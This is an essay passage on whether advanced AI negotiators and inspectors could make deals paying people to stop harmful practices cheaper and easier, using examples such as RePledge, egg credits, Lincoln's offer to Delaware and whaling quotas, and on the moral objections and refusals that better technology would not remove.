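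Advanced AI would probably help most by making deals cheaper to arrange. Software that could find sellers, draft terms and handle payments for almost nothing would make very small trades worthwhile. Ordinary technology has already helped, and Pelc thinks RePledge would now cost a fraction of the $2 million. AI inspectors could also make cheating easier to catch, but they couldn't determine whether a seller would have changed without the payment, which is uncertain for both the egg credits and the stunners.

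Better technology won't settle the moral objections. Someone who thinks a farmer has no right to cage hens will still think so if the paperwork gets cheaper. But an AI negotiator could sometimes get around the objections by changing what the money is for. A buyer who won't pay a farmer to stop being cruel may be happy to pay for a new barn that costs the same and helps the hens just as much. AI systems that hold power themselves might not share the human distaste for paying someone to stop being cruel.

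It also wouldn't have helped much with the refusals that mattered most. Delaware's lawmakers understood Lincoln's offer and didn't want it. In the whaling dispute, each side could see what the other was likely to do with its quotas. A better negotiator might have found an offer that some of these people would accept, if there was one, but when power is divided, those who want to keep what they have can still refuse.
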